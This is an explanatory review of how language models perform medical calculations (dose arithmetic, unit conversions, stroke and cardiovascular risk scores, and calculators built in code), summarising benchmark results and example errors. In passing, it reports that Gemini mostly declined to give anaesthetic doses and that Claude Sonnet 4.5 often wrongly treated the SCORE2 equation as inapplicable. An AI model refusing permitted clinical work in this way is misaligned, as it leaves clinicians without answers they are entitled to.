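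The wording around a question can determine the answer. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B always got this comparison wrong in its chat format and always got it right in a plain question-and-answer format, so it could evidently compare the two numbers even when it failed to. In an example from *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), an even smaller reasoning model rewrote 8.9 as 8.90 before comparing it with 8.11 and got the right answer.

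Larger models have mostly overcome this problem. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models of 2025 on finding the largest or smallest number in a short list, and all scored above 95%. It was harder for the models to place a number in the right interval, which they must do to look up a child's weight band in a dosing table. Without written reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick did this correctly 76% of the time and DeepSeek v3.1 81%. DeepSeek's score rose to 99.8% with reasoning.

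### What written reasoning changes

Kreitner and colleagues also gave the models sums with up to 15 significant digits and forbade calculators. The table shows how often GPT-5 got every digit right and the average number of tokens it used.

| Task | Minimal reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% (21 tokens) | 98.4% (3,779 tokens) |
| Multiplication | 14.2% (21 tokens) | 97.8% (8,749 tokens) |
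| Division | 6.6% (22 tokens) | 91.4% (16,165 tokens) |

The scores for minimal reasoning overstate the problem for dosing. GPT-5's multiplications in that mode were accurate to between four and five digits on average, by the researchers' measure of relative error, and no dose needs more precision than that. The researchers also couldn't rule out that GPT-5 used a hidden calculator.

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) used clinical sums, which are closer to dose calculations. Without reasoning, Qwen3 got 95.5% of one-step sums right but only 68% of three-step ones. If each step independently had a 95.5% chance of being right, all three would be right 87% of the time, so something else also made longer calculations harder, perhaps having to keep track of intermediate results. With reasoning, Qwen3's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93%. Calculating a pump rate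 often takes at least three steps, so an assistant should write them out.

Medical training didn't help. On three-step sums, MedGemma scored 63.5% and the general-purpose Gemma 68%. Meditron3-Llama scored 38%, against 55% for Llama 3.1.

### The same amount in another unit

A dose of 0.5 g is the same as 500 mg or half a gram, and the way a user writes it shouldn't affect the answer. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested this with 3,600 short word problems. Adding versions of many of them with a quantity rewritten as a fraction, percentage, number word, converted unit or power of ten brought the total to 8,600 questions. Five open-weight systems answered them all. Two were the same Qwen model at different levels of compression, here called A (more compressed) and B.

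| System | Original wording | Fractions | Converted units | All versions of a problem right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 91.5% | 99.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, A | 99.5% | 92.8% | 99.7% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, B | 99.5% | 91.0% | 99.9% | 93.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 87.4% | 69.9% | 84.8% |

Mistral Small 4 stands out for how much its accuracy fell when problems were converted to smaller units. On the 1,000 problems with both versions, it was right 98% of the time with the original units and 69.9% with the smaller ones. Of its 301 wrong answers with the smaller units, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000.

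In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 cm long, and the total length must be given in metres. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 cm but gave its final answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. The same mistake with three 125-microgram tablets would turn a total dose of 375 micrograms (0.375 mg) into 375 mg.

Nearly all of the 265 errors came from two kinds of problem. Mistral got 44.3% of the converted questions right when it had to multiply a length, 61% when it had to find a fraction of a container's capacity, and 98% when it had to add two volumes. The 69.9% is therefore an average for this mix of questions, and the error rate for dosing questions could be much higher or lower. Mistral also showed little or no working. Its median reply to the converted questions was 11 tokens, compared with 168 to 205 for the Qwen systems. That may partly explain why the Qwen systems did better,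 though Atta-Duncan didn't test this.

Other apparent failures came from the marking program. When a question used powers of ten, many models answered in the same form, such as 1.494 × 10⁴ litres. The program couldn't read numbers written with a multiplication sign, although the instructions didn't rule them out, and it gave Mistral 0.5% on these questions. Mistral's score rose to 99.6% after Atta-Duncan converted such answers to a form the program could read. Some of the Qwen systems' answers were incomplete because they had reached the length limit. The program could read "3630 meters", which was wrong by a factor of 100. A check on the format alone would reject many correct doses and accept errors of that kind.

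Atta-Duncan also tried using the rewritten questions to detect errors. Each system answered three versions of a problem, and any disagreement counted as a warning. Over 1,200 trials, rewriting the quantities produced 122 warnings, 121 of them false alarms. Rewording the question without changing the numbers produced 15 warnings and was no worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

In a false alarm, two of the three answers agreed and were right, but the third differed, probably often because the rewriting had caused a mistake. When all three answers agreed, they were always right. The test used only 120 easy problems on which the systems made very few errors, so it can't show which method would work better on hard dosing questions. A hospital that used the rewriting method would still have to expect many false alarms.

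### Shortcuts for comparing amounts

A model can decide which of two amounts is larger without converting them to the same unit. Sasaki and colleagues tested seven open Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were usually right when the amounts were far apart, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they were close. Questions that mixed metric and imperial units, such as kilograms and pounds, tended to be harder.

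The pattern suggests that the models combine two rough clues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the clues conflict, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit. A formula that used only these clues explained about 76% of the variation in one model's preferences when the two lengths were close, while the true difference in length explained about 2%. When the researchers altered the parts of the model's internal activity that represented the clues, its answers changed as predicted more often than when they altered the parts that represented the actual lengths.

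"Close" amounts here can differ by a factor of up to about 1.6, so a dose of 1,500 mg and a limit of 1 g would be a close pair. A tenfold overdose would be much easier for the models to recognise. These models were fairly small, though, and answered immediately. An assistant that first writes "1,500 mg is 1.5 g" only has to compare 1.5 with 1.

### A change of unit halfway through

Writing out the steps helps only if the model keeps track of the unit in each one. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked 13 models to finish partly worked solutions to school maths problems. In one problem, a man jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the model has to give his total in hours. The altered solution converts the original's 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds, which is correct, but the model must then divide by 3,600 instead of 60.

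Changing the unit reduced accuracy by an average of 8.6 percentage points, from 94.8% to 86.2%. Ministral 3B lost 33 points, GPT-4o-mini lost 20, GPT-5.2 lost 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2. Aravindan and Kejriwal write that unit errors "frequently cascade silently". In a problem that asked for minutes, GPT-4o-mini accepted a figure in the wrong unit, calculated from it and reported 9,600 seconds without mentioning the change of unit.

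That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The altered steps were valid, so the study tested whether models could handle an unexpected unit, not whether they could detect an incorrect one. Many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. There were only 100 problems, and the drop in accuracy was statistically significant only for the two models with the largest drops, and for one of those, GPT-4o-mini, only by a lenient standard. The study also inserted plainly wrong arithmetic, which reduced accuracy by 18 points on average but hardly affected some of the larger models.

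Unit errors are still a risk when one program passes a number to another without its unit. Wang and colleagues list three ways to get a unit wrong: skipping the conversion, converting with the wrong factor or in the wrong direction, and misreading the label. Their example of a misread label is confusing mEq/L with mmol/L, units for the concentration of salts in the blood. The two are equal for potassium, but 1 mmol of calcium is 2 mEq, so an assistant that treats the units as the same will be right for potassium and wrong by a factor of two for calcium.

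### Nine questions and ten patients

The best-known comparison with nurses is *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, which gave the same nine questions to 101 nurses and three models in mid-2024. One question concerned a 10 kg child who needed 10 mg/kg of dipyrone, a painkiller, from a bottle containing 1.25 g in every 5 mL. The dose is 100 mg and the concentration is 250 mg/mL, so the child needs 0.4 mL. The question also gave the bottle's size, 50 mL, which isn't needed for the calculation.

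Of the three models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude answered all nine questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got three wrong. The nurses' average accuracy was 93%, ranging from 83% on the hardest question to 99% on the easiest. The study also reported that the models were much faster, but the nurses' average time was 27 minutes with a standard deviation of more than two hours, which suggests that some of them left the survey open while they did something else.

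A perfect score on nine questions is weak evidence of safety. A model that gets one such question in ten wrong will still answer all nine correctly 39% of the time:

0.9⁹ = 0.39

A model would have to answer about 300 questions without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000. The nine questions do show that the two larger models could do this kind of sum. They also show that Llama 3 8B was too unreliable to use, because a model that rarely makes mistakes would be unlikely to get three of nine wrong.

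The models did much worse in *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Suppan, Fubini and colleagues, 2025). The Geneva team asked them for the maximum safe dose of a local anaesthetic for ten invented patients. An overdose can cause seizures or stop the heart. ChatGPT exceeded the reference limit in nine of ten cases and Copilot in six of the nine it answered. The doses that exceeded the limit averaged about three times the limit. Gemini mostly declined to give a dose.

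Much of this was a disagreement about the rule. The reference method caps the weight at 70 kg, uses the patient's ideal weight in some cases, and reduces the dose by 20% for one risk factor, such as being 70 or older, or by 30% for two or more. Suppose a tall 90 kg patient aged 75 has no other risk factors, and the drug's limit is 3 mg/kg:

Simple rule: 90 × 3 = 270 mg

Reference rule: 70 × 3 × 0.8 = 168 mg

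Both multiplications are correct, but the simple rule gives 61% more. When Suppan and colleagues graded the answers by actual weight alone, ChatGPT's overdose rate fell from 90% to 40% and Copilot's from 67% to 33%. For four patients, the two assistants also gave identical answers, three of which were overdoses. Independent arithmetic errors would rarely match like that, so both assistants probably applied the same unsuitable rule.

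The test counted any excess as an overdose, so Copilot's 10 mL against a limit of 9 mL counted the same as ChatGPT's 64 mL against a limit of 18 mL. The percentages are also very rough, because there were only ten patients and one answer for each. But 64 mL is a dangerous dose, and one example is enough to show that a model can make an error that large.

### Newer models

The models in both studies date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested newer models on medical physics calculations, including radiation doses. GPT-6 Astra got every question right, while Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored between 99% and 100%. Medical physics is a different field from medication dosing, but these results make it likely that the best models now do ordinary dose arithmetic almost perfectly when the question contains the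 right numbers and rule.

The researchers read all nine answers from these four models that the grader had marked wrong. Four of the answers followed a published standard where the test departed from it or left a choice open. The other five were real errors. One left out a correction factor, one used the wrong reference temperature, and three misplaced a decimal point, which made a radiation dose ten times too large or too small.

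A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers could instead choose Mistral Small 4, another 2026 model, because its weights are public. The hospital should test the model on its own drugs and units, with enough questions to reveal a rare tenfold error.

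## Computing risk scores and risk percentages

Before anyone calculates a dose, a doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug, and for many long-term medicines that decision depends on an estimate of risk. Atrial fibrillation, for example, is an irregular heart rhythm that makes a stroke about five times as likely, because clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. Anticoagulants prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so doctors estimate the patient's risk of stroke before prescribing them.

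### A stroke score and its threshold

*Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines* (Rienstra, Tzeis and colleagues, 2024) explains CHA2DS2-VA, the score that European doctors now use unless they have a locally tested one. The name abbreviates the score's criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 |
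| Age 75 or over | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot in an artery | 2 |
| Disease of the blood vessels | 1 |

Under the guideline, doctors should prescribe an anticoagulant at 2 points or more and consider one at 1 point. A 68-year-old man with diabetes has 2 points, so he should be on the drug. If his hospital letter never mentions diabetes and only a blood sugar result reveals it, an assistant that searches for the diagnosis will give him 1 point, and he may go untreated. The same oversight in an 80-year-old with heart failure and diabetes lowers the score from 4 to 3, and an anticoagulant is still recommended.

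An assistant can also make an error by mixing versions of the score. The older CHA2DS2-VASc gave women an extra point, and the European guideline of the time set their threshold one point higher to match. A 60-year-old woman whose only risk factor is high blood pressure scores 2 on the old version and 1 on the new one, CHA2DS2-VA. Under either guideline, her doctor should consider an anticoagulant. An assistant that combined the old score with the new threshold would firmly recommend one. Both versions may stay in use for some time, since *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* describes the removal of the sex criterion as an open question.

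### Models against medical trainees

An assistant first has to recognise which calculator a patient needs. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* with 1,009 questions about 35 calculators. They cut off published case reports just before the doctors reported a score, then asked which calculator to use. The models chose from four calculators and "none of the above", and didn't have to calculate anything.

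Nine models answered the whole set, and a medical student and a first-year resident answered 100 of the questions without looking anything up. The trainees got 90% and 69% right, and they chose the same answer on only 69 questions. OpenAI's o1, the best model, got 66% on the same 100 questions, clearly below one trainee and close to the other. It scored 75.4% on the whole set, which suggests that the 100 questions were harder than average.

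The researchers also read the models' wrong answers. Among the best models, 49.3% of errors came from misunderstanding the case and only 7.1% from a lack of knowledge about the calculator. In the rest, the model either chose another calculator that could also be appropriate or didn't explain its choice. GPT-4o, for example, tended to treat a new organ failure score as unnecessary if the patient already had one, although doctors repeat that score to follow the illness.

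One of the knowledge errors is debatable. The researchers faulted o1 for stating that a US heart-risk calculator is only for people without heart disease, but the standard US equations do estimate the risk of a first event. All nine models are now out of date, and more recent studies have asked models to produce the risk figure itself.

### Easy sums and difficult criteria

Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, used real hospital documents from a Berlin heart centre for 179 patients with atrial fibrillation and 76 with a severely narrowed heart valve. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, calculated the older stroke score, a bleeding score called HAS-BLED, and EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. Two cardiologists independently worked out the reference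 answers, and a third settled their disagreements.

Most of the models' mistakes were in assigning points rather than adding them. For the stroke score, the points each model listed added up to its stated total more than 97% of the time. HAS-BLED gives a point for high blood pressure only if the upper reading is above 160, but models often gave it to patients whose pressure was well controlled. The stroke score does count treated high blood pressure, so the rule differs between two scores that doctors use for the same patient.

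On average, the models judged 91.7% of the stroke score's individual criteria correctly. That sounds high, but the older score has seven criteria. If the errors were independent, a model would get all seven right only 55% of the time:

0.917⁷ = 0.55

The true figure is probably somewhat different, because errors tend to cluster in difficult cases.

The team then wrote precise instructions for each criterion, such as using the latest blood sugar test to detect diabetes that a letter doesn't mention, and had a program do the final calculation. Average agreement with the experts across the three scores rose from 0.32 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another version also used a program for the calculation but had the models look up the criteria in published papers, and it reached only 0.39. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from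 the cardiologists' instructions, which might not work as well with another hospital's letters.

Treating doctors did no better than the unaided models. The scores in their notes had an average agreement of 0.31 and tended to underestimate the risk. Some doctors had probably copied an old score, so the result reflects routine practice rather than how accurately a careful doctor can score risk.

Among 142 patients with a stroke score from a doctor, the instructed version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly raised 11 scores to the treatment threshold and lowered two below it. But the researchers used a threshold of 2 for everyone. If any of the 11 patients were women who got one of their 2 points for being female, doctors only had to consider the drug under the guideline of the time.

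Some criteria have no clear right answer, so a model that differs from one doctor on them isn't necessarily wrong. The models were less accurate on the parts of EuroSCORE II that need interpretation, such as how far heart disease limits a patient's activity, and the cardiologists also disagreed most about these. The HEART score for chest pain includes a criterion for how strongly the patient's account suggests a heart problem. In *Performance of the HEART Score in pre-hospital settings*, ambulance staff and emergency doctors scored the same 331 patients. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest for the patient's account and the ECG.

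A model should at least give the same patient the same risk score each time. In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* (Heston and Lewis, 2024), ChatGPT-4 scored simulated patients five times each. Its scores correlated well with the correct ones overall, but they varied when it scored the same patient again.

A correctly calculated score can also mislead if the patient differs from the people researchers studied to develop it. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Predictive Performance of Stroke and Bleeding* found that dialysis patients with 0 or 1 point on the older stroke score had more strokes than the score predicts. An assistant that adds up the points correctly could still falsely reassure such a patient.

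### When the calculation is the hard part

With equations, the inputs are usually plain numbers and the calculation is where models fail. EuroSCORE II multiplies each patient characteristic by a weight, adds the results to get a total, y, and converts that into a probability:

risk = eʸ ÷ (1 + eʸ)

If y is −3.2, the risk is 3.9%, and if y is −3.0, it is 4.7%. Roeschl and colleagues divided patients into risk groups at 4% and 8%, so mistaking −3.2 for −3.0 would put a patient in a higher group. For five of the six models, the stated risk matched the one calculated from the model's own inputs in at most 15.8% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, but many of its results also could not be reproduced from the inputs it listed.

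In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with SCORE2, a European equation for the ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke. They gave 11 models 30 invented patient cases, each in Portuguese and English. The models had to recall the equation and the guideline's thresholds from memory. The models extracted the inputs almost perfectly, but their risk figures were off by an average of 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, usually too low.

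Errors of that size matter because the risk categories are narrow. Under the guideline, high risk starts at 5% and very high risk at 10% for people aged 50 to 69. If a patient's true risk is 6% and the model outputs 4%, the patient is left out of the high-risk group and may not get a cholesterol-lowering drug.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 gave a risk percentage in all 40 cases where the equation applied, but in 9 to 13 of those cases each model assigned a risk category that didn't match its own percentage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest average error, but it gave a percentage in only 18 cases because it often wrongly treated the equation as inapplicable.

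When the researchers put the models' extracted values into the real equation, agreement with the experts' risk categories rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. Without this step, agreement for the same patients ranged from 0.15 to 0.61. Eight clinicians who classified all 30 patients averaged 0.52, with individual scores from 0.15 to 0.93. The marking was harsh on GPT-5, which lost accuracy for declining to classify patients whose notes didn't mention smoking, even though smoking is one of the equation's inputs.

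The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may calculate better, but they still have to use the current equation and the right time period. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (2026) describes the newer US equations, PREVENT, which drop race and add kidney function, body mass index and statin use. Under the 2026 guideline, doctors should consider a statin for people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. A 10% risk over ten years is far more serious, so doctors need to know the time period a percentage covers before using it to decide on a statin.

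### Relative risk, absolute risk and number needed to treat

Suppose a drug lowers the chance of a stroke over five years from 4% to 3%. There are three common ways to express the benefit:

- Relative risk reduction: the fall as a share of the original risk, (4 − 3) ÷ 4 = 25%.
- Absolute risk reduction: the difference between the two risks, 4 − 3 = 1 percentage point.
- Number needed to treat: how many people have to take the drug to prevent one stroke, 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100.

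All three are correct, but "cuts your risk by a quarter" sounds much more impressive than "99 out of 100 people get no benefit". The relative reduction also doesn't show how much the benefit depends on the patient's starting risk.

| Risk without the drug | Risk with it | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 25% | 0.1 points | 1,000 |
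| 4% | 3% | 25% | 1 point | 100 |
| 20% | 15% | 25% | 5 points | 20 |

Relative reductions are still useful because they tend to carry over better from one group of patients to another. *Relative risk reduction is not enough* recommends applying a suitable relative reduction to the individual patient's own risk over a stated period. An error in that risk makes the estimated benefit wrong too. If a model puts a patient's risk at 4% when it is really 6%, a drug with a 25% relative reduction appears to have a number needed to treat of 100 instead of 67.

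Published figures can also be wrong. *The Number Needed to Treat* (Suissa, 2015) describes a trial in very elderly people with high blood pressure, which reported that doctors would need to treat 94 people for two years to prevent one stroke. The correct number was 63. Such errors arise when researchers use simple proportions and ignore differences in how long they followed each patient.

Little research seems to have tested directly whether models convert correctly between these measures. The arithmetic is simple enough that leading models probably manage it when they have both risks. The greater danger is that an assistant gives only the relative figure, or reads a 25% relative reduction as a drop of 25 percentage points.

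### How chatbots describe risk to patients

In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to use one of three chatbots to learn about breast or prostate cancer screening. Raters scored the replies on criteria that included whether they gave numbers for the benefits and harms. The replies that participants got without guidance earned 17% of the available points on one scale and 13% on another.

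The participants' questions were short, with a median of seven words, and many of the points were for details about specific tests that they hadn't been told to ask about. Reminding participants to ask about options, advantages, risks and the likelihood of each outcome raised the scores moderately. In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote detailed questions themselves, some with explicit requests for absolute effects, but ChatGPT and Gemini still earned less than half the points. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5, so current assistants may well do better.

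Chatbots can also overestimate the risks described by words such as "rare". In European guidance on side effects, "rare" means 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, and "common" means 1% to 10%. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots to put numbers on such terms. The average answer for "rare" was 4.2%, 42 times the top of the European range, and the answers for "common" ranged from 16.5% to 65.5%. Members of the public guess even higher for "rare", at about 10%, but a patient who trusted the chatbot could still refuse a useful drug out of fear of a side effect that affects at most 1 in 1,000 patients.

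When the researchers didn't insist on a number, the chatbots failed to give one in 31% to 94% of replies, depending on the model. They omitted it more often when the patient sounded anxious.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the reverse task of turning probabilities into words. They gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as cancer or a severe drug allergy and had them choose from seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's choices were within 8 percentage points of experts' definitions of the phrases on average, while most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points.

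The models also had to describe how certain each prediction was, and all did this poorly. Even GPT-5.4 mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the simulated predictions agreed closely or varied widely. A patient would learn little from these phrases about how much to trust the estimate.

An assistant can avoid many of these problems by stating risks as numbers. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* recommends giving absolute risks with a baseline and, where helpful, expressing them as a number out of 100 similar patients. For the stroke drug, the reply might be: "Out of 100 people with your risk, about 4 will have a stroke in the next five years without this drug, and about 3 will have one if they all take it." The reply should also give the risk of serious bleeding in the same form and over the same five years, so the patient can compare the two.

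## Handing the calculation to a calculator or code

Ferreira Santos and colleagues made every model's SCORE2 risk categories more accurate by putting the model's inputs into the real equation. Developers can build the same step into an assistant, so that software does the arithmetic every time. The main designs differ in who writes the formula and when. For the 14 kg child who needs paracetamol, they would work like this:

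- Code for each case. The model recalls the rule, reads the question and writes a short program containing 14 * 15 / 24, which a Python interpreter runs. The next parent's question gets a new program.
- A fixed library. Programmers write and test a paracetamol calculator in advance. The model picks it from a list and supplies the child's weight and the strength of the syrup.
- A build-once tool. A strong model writes the calculator from a published rule, and software tests it on examples with known answers. Every later question uses the same code, and a model only fills in the inputs.

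| Design | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Code for each case | Arithmetic slips | Wrong formula, wrong conversion factor, wrong inputs, code that won't run |
| Fixed library | Arithmetic slips and misremembered formulas | Wrong choice of calculator, wrong inputs, calculators missing from the library |
| Build-once tool | Arithmetic slips and most misremembered formulas | Wrong inputs, any mistake in the tool itself |

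### Calculators against code alone

*Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell, Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared models that could retrieve reference material with models that could run code and models that could call single-task clinical calculators. The calculators worked better than retrieval alone or code alone. According to a 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, the calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for systems based on Llama models and from 64% to 4.8% for systems based on GPT models.

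These were general clinical calculations rather than dose calculations, and the models are now old. Khandekar and colleagues also criticized an earlier version of this work and a similar project for using small or automatically built tests. The ranking is still believable, because code can't correct the error when the model supplies the wrong formula.

Wang and colleagues show this in detail with MedRaC, which searches a collection of formulas for the one that matches the question and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes Python code to calculate the patient's result, and an interpreter runs it. The team also tested the formula search and the code execution separately. The table shows how many errors Llama 3.1 8B made on the 940 cleaned MedCalc-Bench cases.

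| Error type | No help | Python only | Formula only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Missing value | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Wrong value from the note | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Clinical misinterpretation | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

Using Python removed about four-fifths of the arithmetic errors but didn't reduce errors in the formulas. It also barely reduced unit errors, which matters for dosing. Python multiplies by whatever factor the model writes, even when it should divide. Giving the model the formula reduced unit errors more, probably because the formula specifies the unit for each value. Python can't have caused the 74 arithmetic errors that remained when the model had both, so they presumably came from badly written expressions or from the language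 model that judged the answers.

When the team took Python away from the full system, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 53.1%, a much smaller loss than removing the formulas had caused. (Zhong and colleagues assume that the 64.7% belongs to Llama 3.1 8B, but it exactly matches GPT-4o-mini's results, 608 correct answers in 940.)

### Where a worked example did better

MedRaC was not always the best choice. Wang and colleagues compared it with a prompt that contained one worked example for the same calculator and no code.

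| Model | Equations: example | Equations: MedRaC | Scoring tables: example | Scoring tables: MedRaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.0% | 70.2% | 25.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.9% | 74.5% | 58.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.1% | 78.4% | 60.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 51.0% |

For equations, MedRaC did best with every model except Llama 3.2 3B, which failed to write code that ran. For scoring tables, the worked example beat MedRaC by 10 to 12 percentage points with the three stronger models in the results table. The hard part of a scoring table is deciding whether a finding such as "trace ascites" earns a point. Unlike a formula or an interpreter, a worked example shows how someone made such decisions for another patient. A developer can supply the formula, the interpreter and a worked example together.

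### Training a model to write the code

In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained small models to write a complete script in one go. The script contains the formula, the patient's values and a line that prints the result with its unit. An interpreter runs the script, and the user sees the output.

This study is unusual in reporting dosing separately. Of the 40 dosing cases in the original MedCalc-Bench, Llama 3 8B got one right when it reasoned in words after seeing a worked example. After training on scripts, it got 17 right. Further training on pairs of scripts, one correct and one containing a mistake the model had made, raised its score to 26. Mistral 7B went from none to 18, and the extra training didn't help it. GPT-4, which wrote code after seeing one example but had no special training, also got 18.

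Even 26 out of 40 is far too low for a hospital. The scores are also hard to trust, because errors in the original answer key could have raised or lowered them. For example, a model that learned the wrong factor for fentanyl patches from its training data would have earned a mark for repeating it.

Results for other calculators followed the pattern in Wang and colleagues' work. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on laboratory equations rose from 35% with a worked example to 66% with scripts, while its accuracy on risk scores rose only from 20% to 23%. The further training on pairs of scripts reduced the number of scripts with small mistakes, such as a wrong coefficient, from 360 to 312, but increased the number with missing steps or other large faults from 87 to 144.

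Ming and colleagues also wrote a Chinese-language test in which the model had to find and count intensive-care measurements that crossed a threshold. Llama 3 8B counted correctly in 97.6% of cases when trained to write code and in 75.1% when trained to answer directly. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got more than 99% right without this training, so it may benefit stronger models only slightly.

### A tool built once

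Zhong and colleagues moved the formula out of the model's hands altogether. Their system works in three stages:

1. It finds the calculator's rules on medical websites, and a model turns them into a structured list of inputs, formulas and conditions.
2. GPT-5.5 writes a Python program from the list. The system runs the program on eight training examples and returns any mistakes to GPT-5.5, which has up to four rounds to fix them. The system then stores the program.
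3. For each patient, Qwen3-8B, a small model with extra training for this job, fills in the inputs. It sees a list of permitted fields and units and three examples for the same calculator. The stored program does the rest.

Building all 55 calculators took 147 calls to GPT-5.5. After that, processing each patient took under three seconds on two graphics cards. A hospital could therefore run the part that reads patient notes on its own computers.

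On the 1,100 cases of MedCalc-Bench Verified, the full system got 86.73% right. Removing one part at a time gave these results:

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full system | 86.73% |
| Small model without its extra training | 83.73% |
| No field list or examples | 79.18% |
| No tool, with the trained small model answering directly | 69.46% |

Removing the tool takes away the looked-up formula as well as the code, so the 17-point gap between the first and last rows reflects more than arithmetic. GLM-4.6V, a different model, reached 82% on the same cases with open-book prompting, which suggests that much of the gain comes from having the right formula.

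A separate test supports this. The researchers gave the programs perfect inputs, so any wrong answer had to come from the program. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking up the rules or repairing its mistakes, they gave the right answer in 74.45% of cases. With both steps, they were right in 94.91%. None of the programs crashed in either condition, so a program that runs without crashing may still be wrong. Some answers were marked wrong only because they did not match the format or rounding the test required.

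The results also depended on which model wrote the tools. When Qwen3.5-Plus followed the same procedure, its programs crashed 21 times and the system's final accuracy was 76.18%.

The test favoured the system because, although the patients were new, the 55 calculators were the same ones the team had built and repaired using the benchmark's training answers. Zhong and colleagues didn't test calculators outside that set.

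Zhong and colleagues also compare their system's 86.73% with the 86.24% reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026). Anthropic averaged five runs on the Verified cases at the highest effort setting, with the model writing and running Python over several turns. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.24%. The difference between Zhong's system and Sonnet 4.6 is about five cases in 1,100, which could easily be chance. Although their scores were similar, Sonnet had to recall each formula, while Qwen3-8B, the far smaller model in Zhong's system, only had to read the notes.

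### Two wrong answers

The full system got 146 cases wrong. Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of the errors to extraction and 66 to the tools. The split is approximate, because an accuracy of 94.91% with perfect inputs leaves only 56 failures:

1,100 × (1 − 0.9491) = 56

At least ten of the 66 must therefore have another cause. Perhaps the small model wrote a date or unit in a form that counted as correct but that the program couldn't handle.

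One of the extraction errors is the HEART score that came out as 4 instead of 5 because the model didn't infer high cholesterol from the man's statin, atorvastatin. The program added the points correctly:

history 0 + ECG 0 + age 1 + risk factors 1 + troponin 2 = 4

Troponin is a blood marker of heart damage. A third risk factor would have added the missing point. Doctors usually treat scores of 4 to 6 as one moderate-risk group, so the mistake might not have changed his care. The reference answer is also open to question, because doctors prescribe statins to many people with diabetes whatever their cholesterol level. Someone has to decide whether a statin counts as evidence of high cholesterol and write that decision into the instructions, because a better calculator can't settle it.

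The other error is a dosing error, and it came from the tool. It arose in the case that converts 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone to dexamethasone. The small model extracted everything correctly. But GPT-5.5's program identified the drug by looking for "cortisone" in its name before looking for "hydrocortisone". The longer name contains the shorter one, so the program treated the drug as cortisone, a weaker steroid:

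As cortisone: 162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 25 = 4.89 mg

As hydrocortisone: 162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 20 = 6.11 mg

The tool's dose of 4.89 mg looks plausible but is about a fifth too low compared with either 6.11 mg or the benchmark's 6.029 mg. A programmer could fix the fault by swapping two lines of code.

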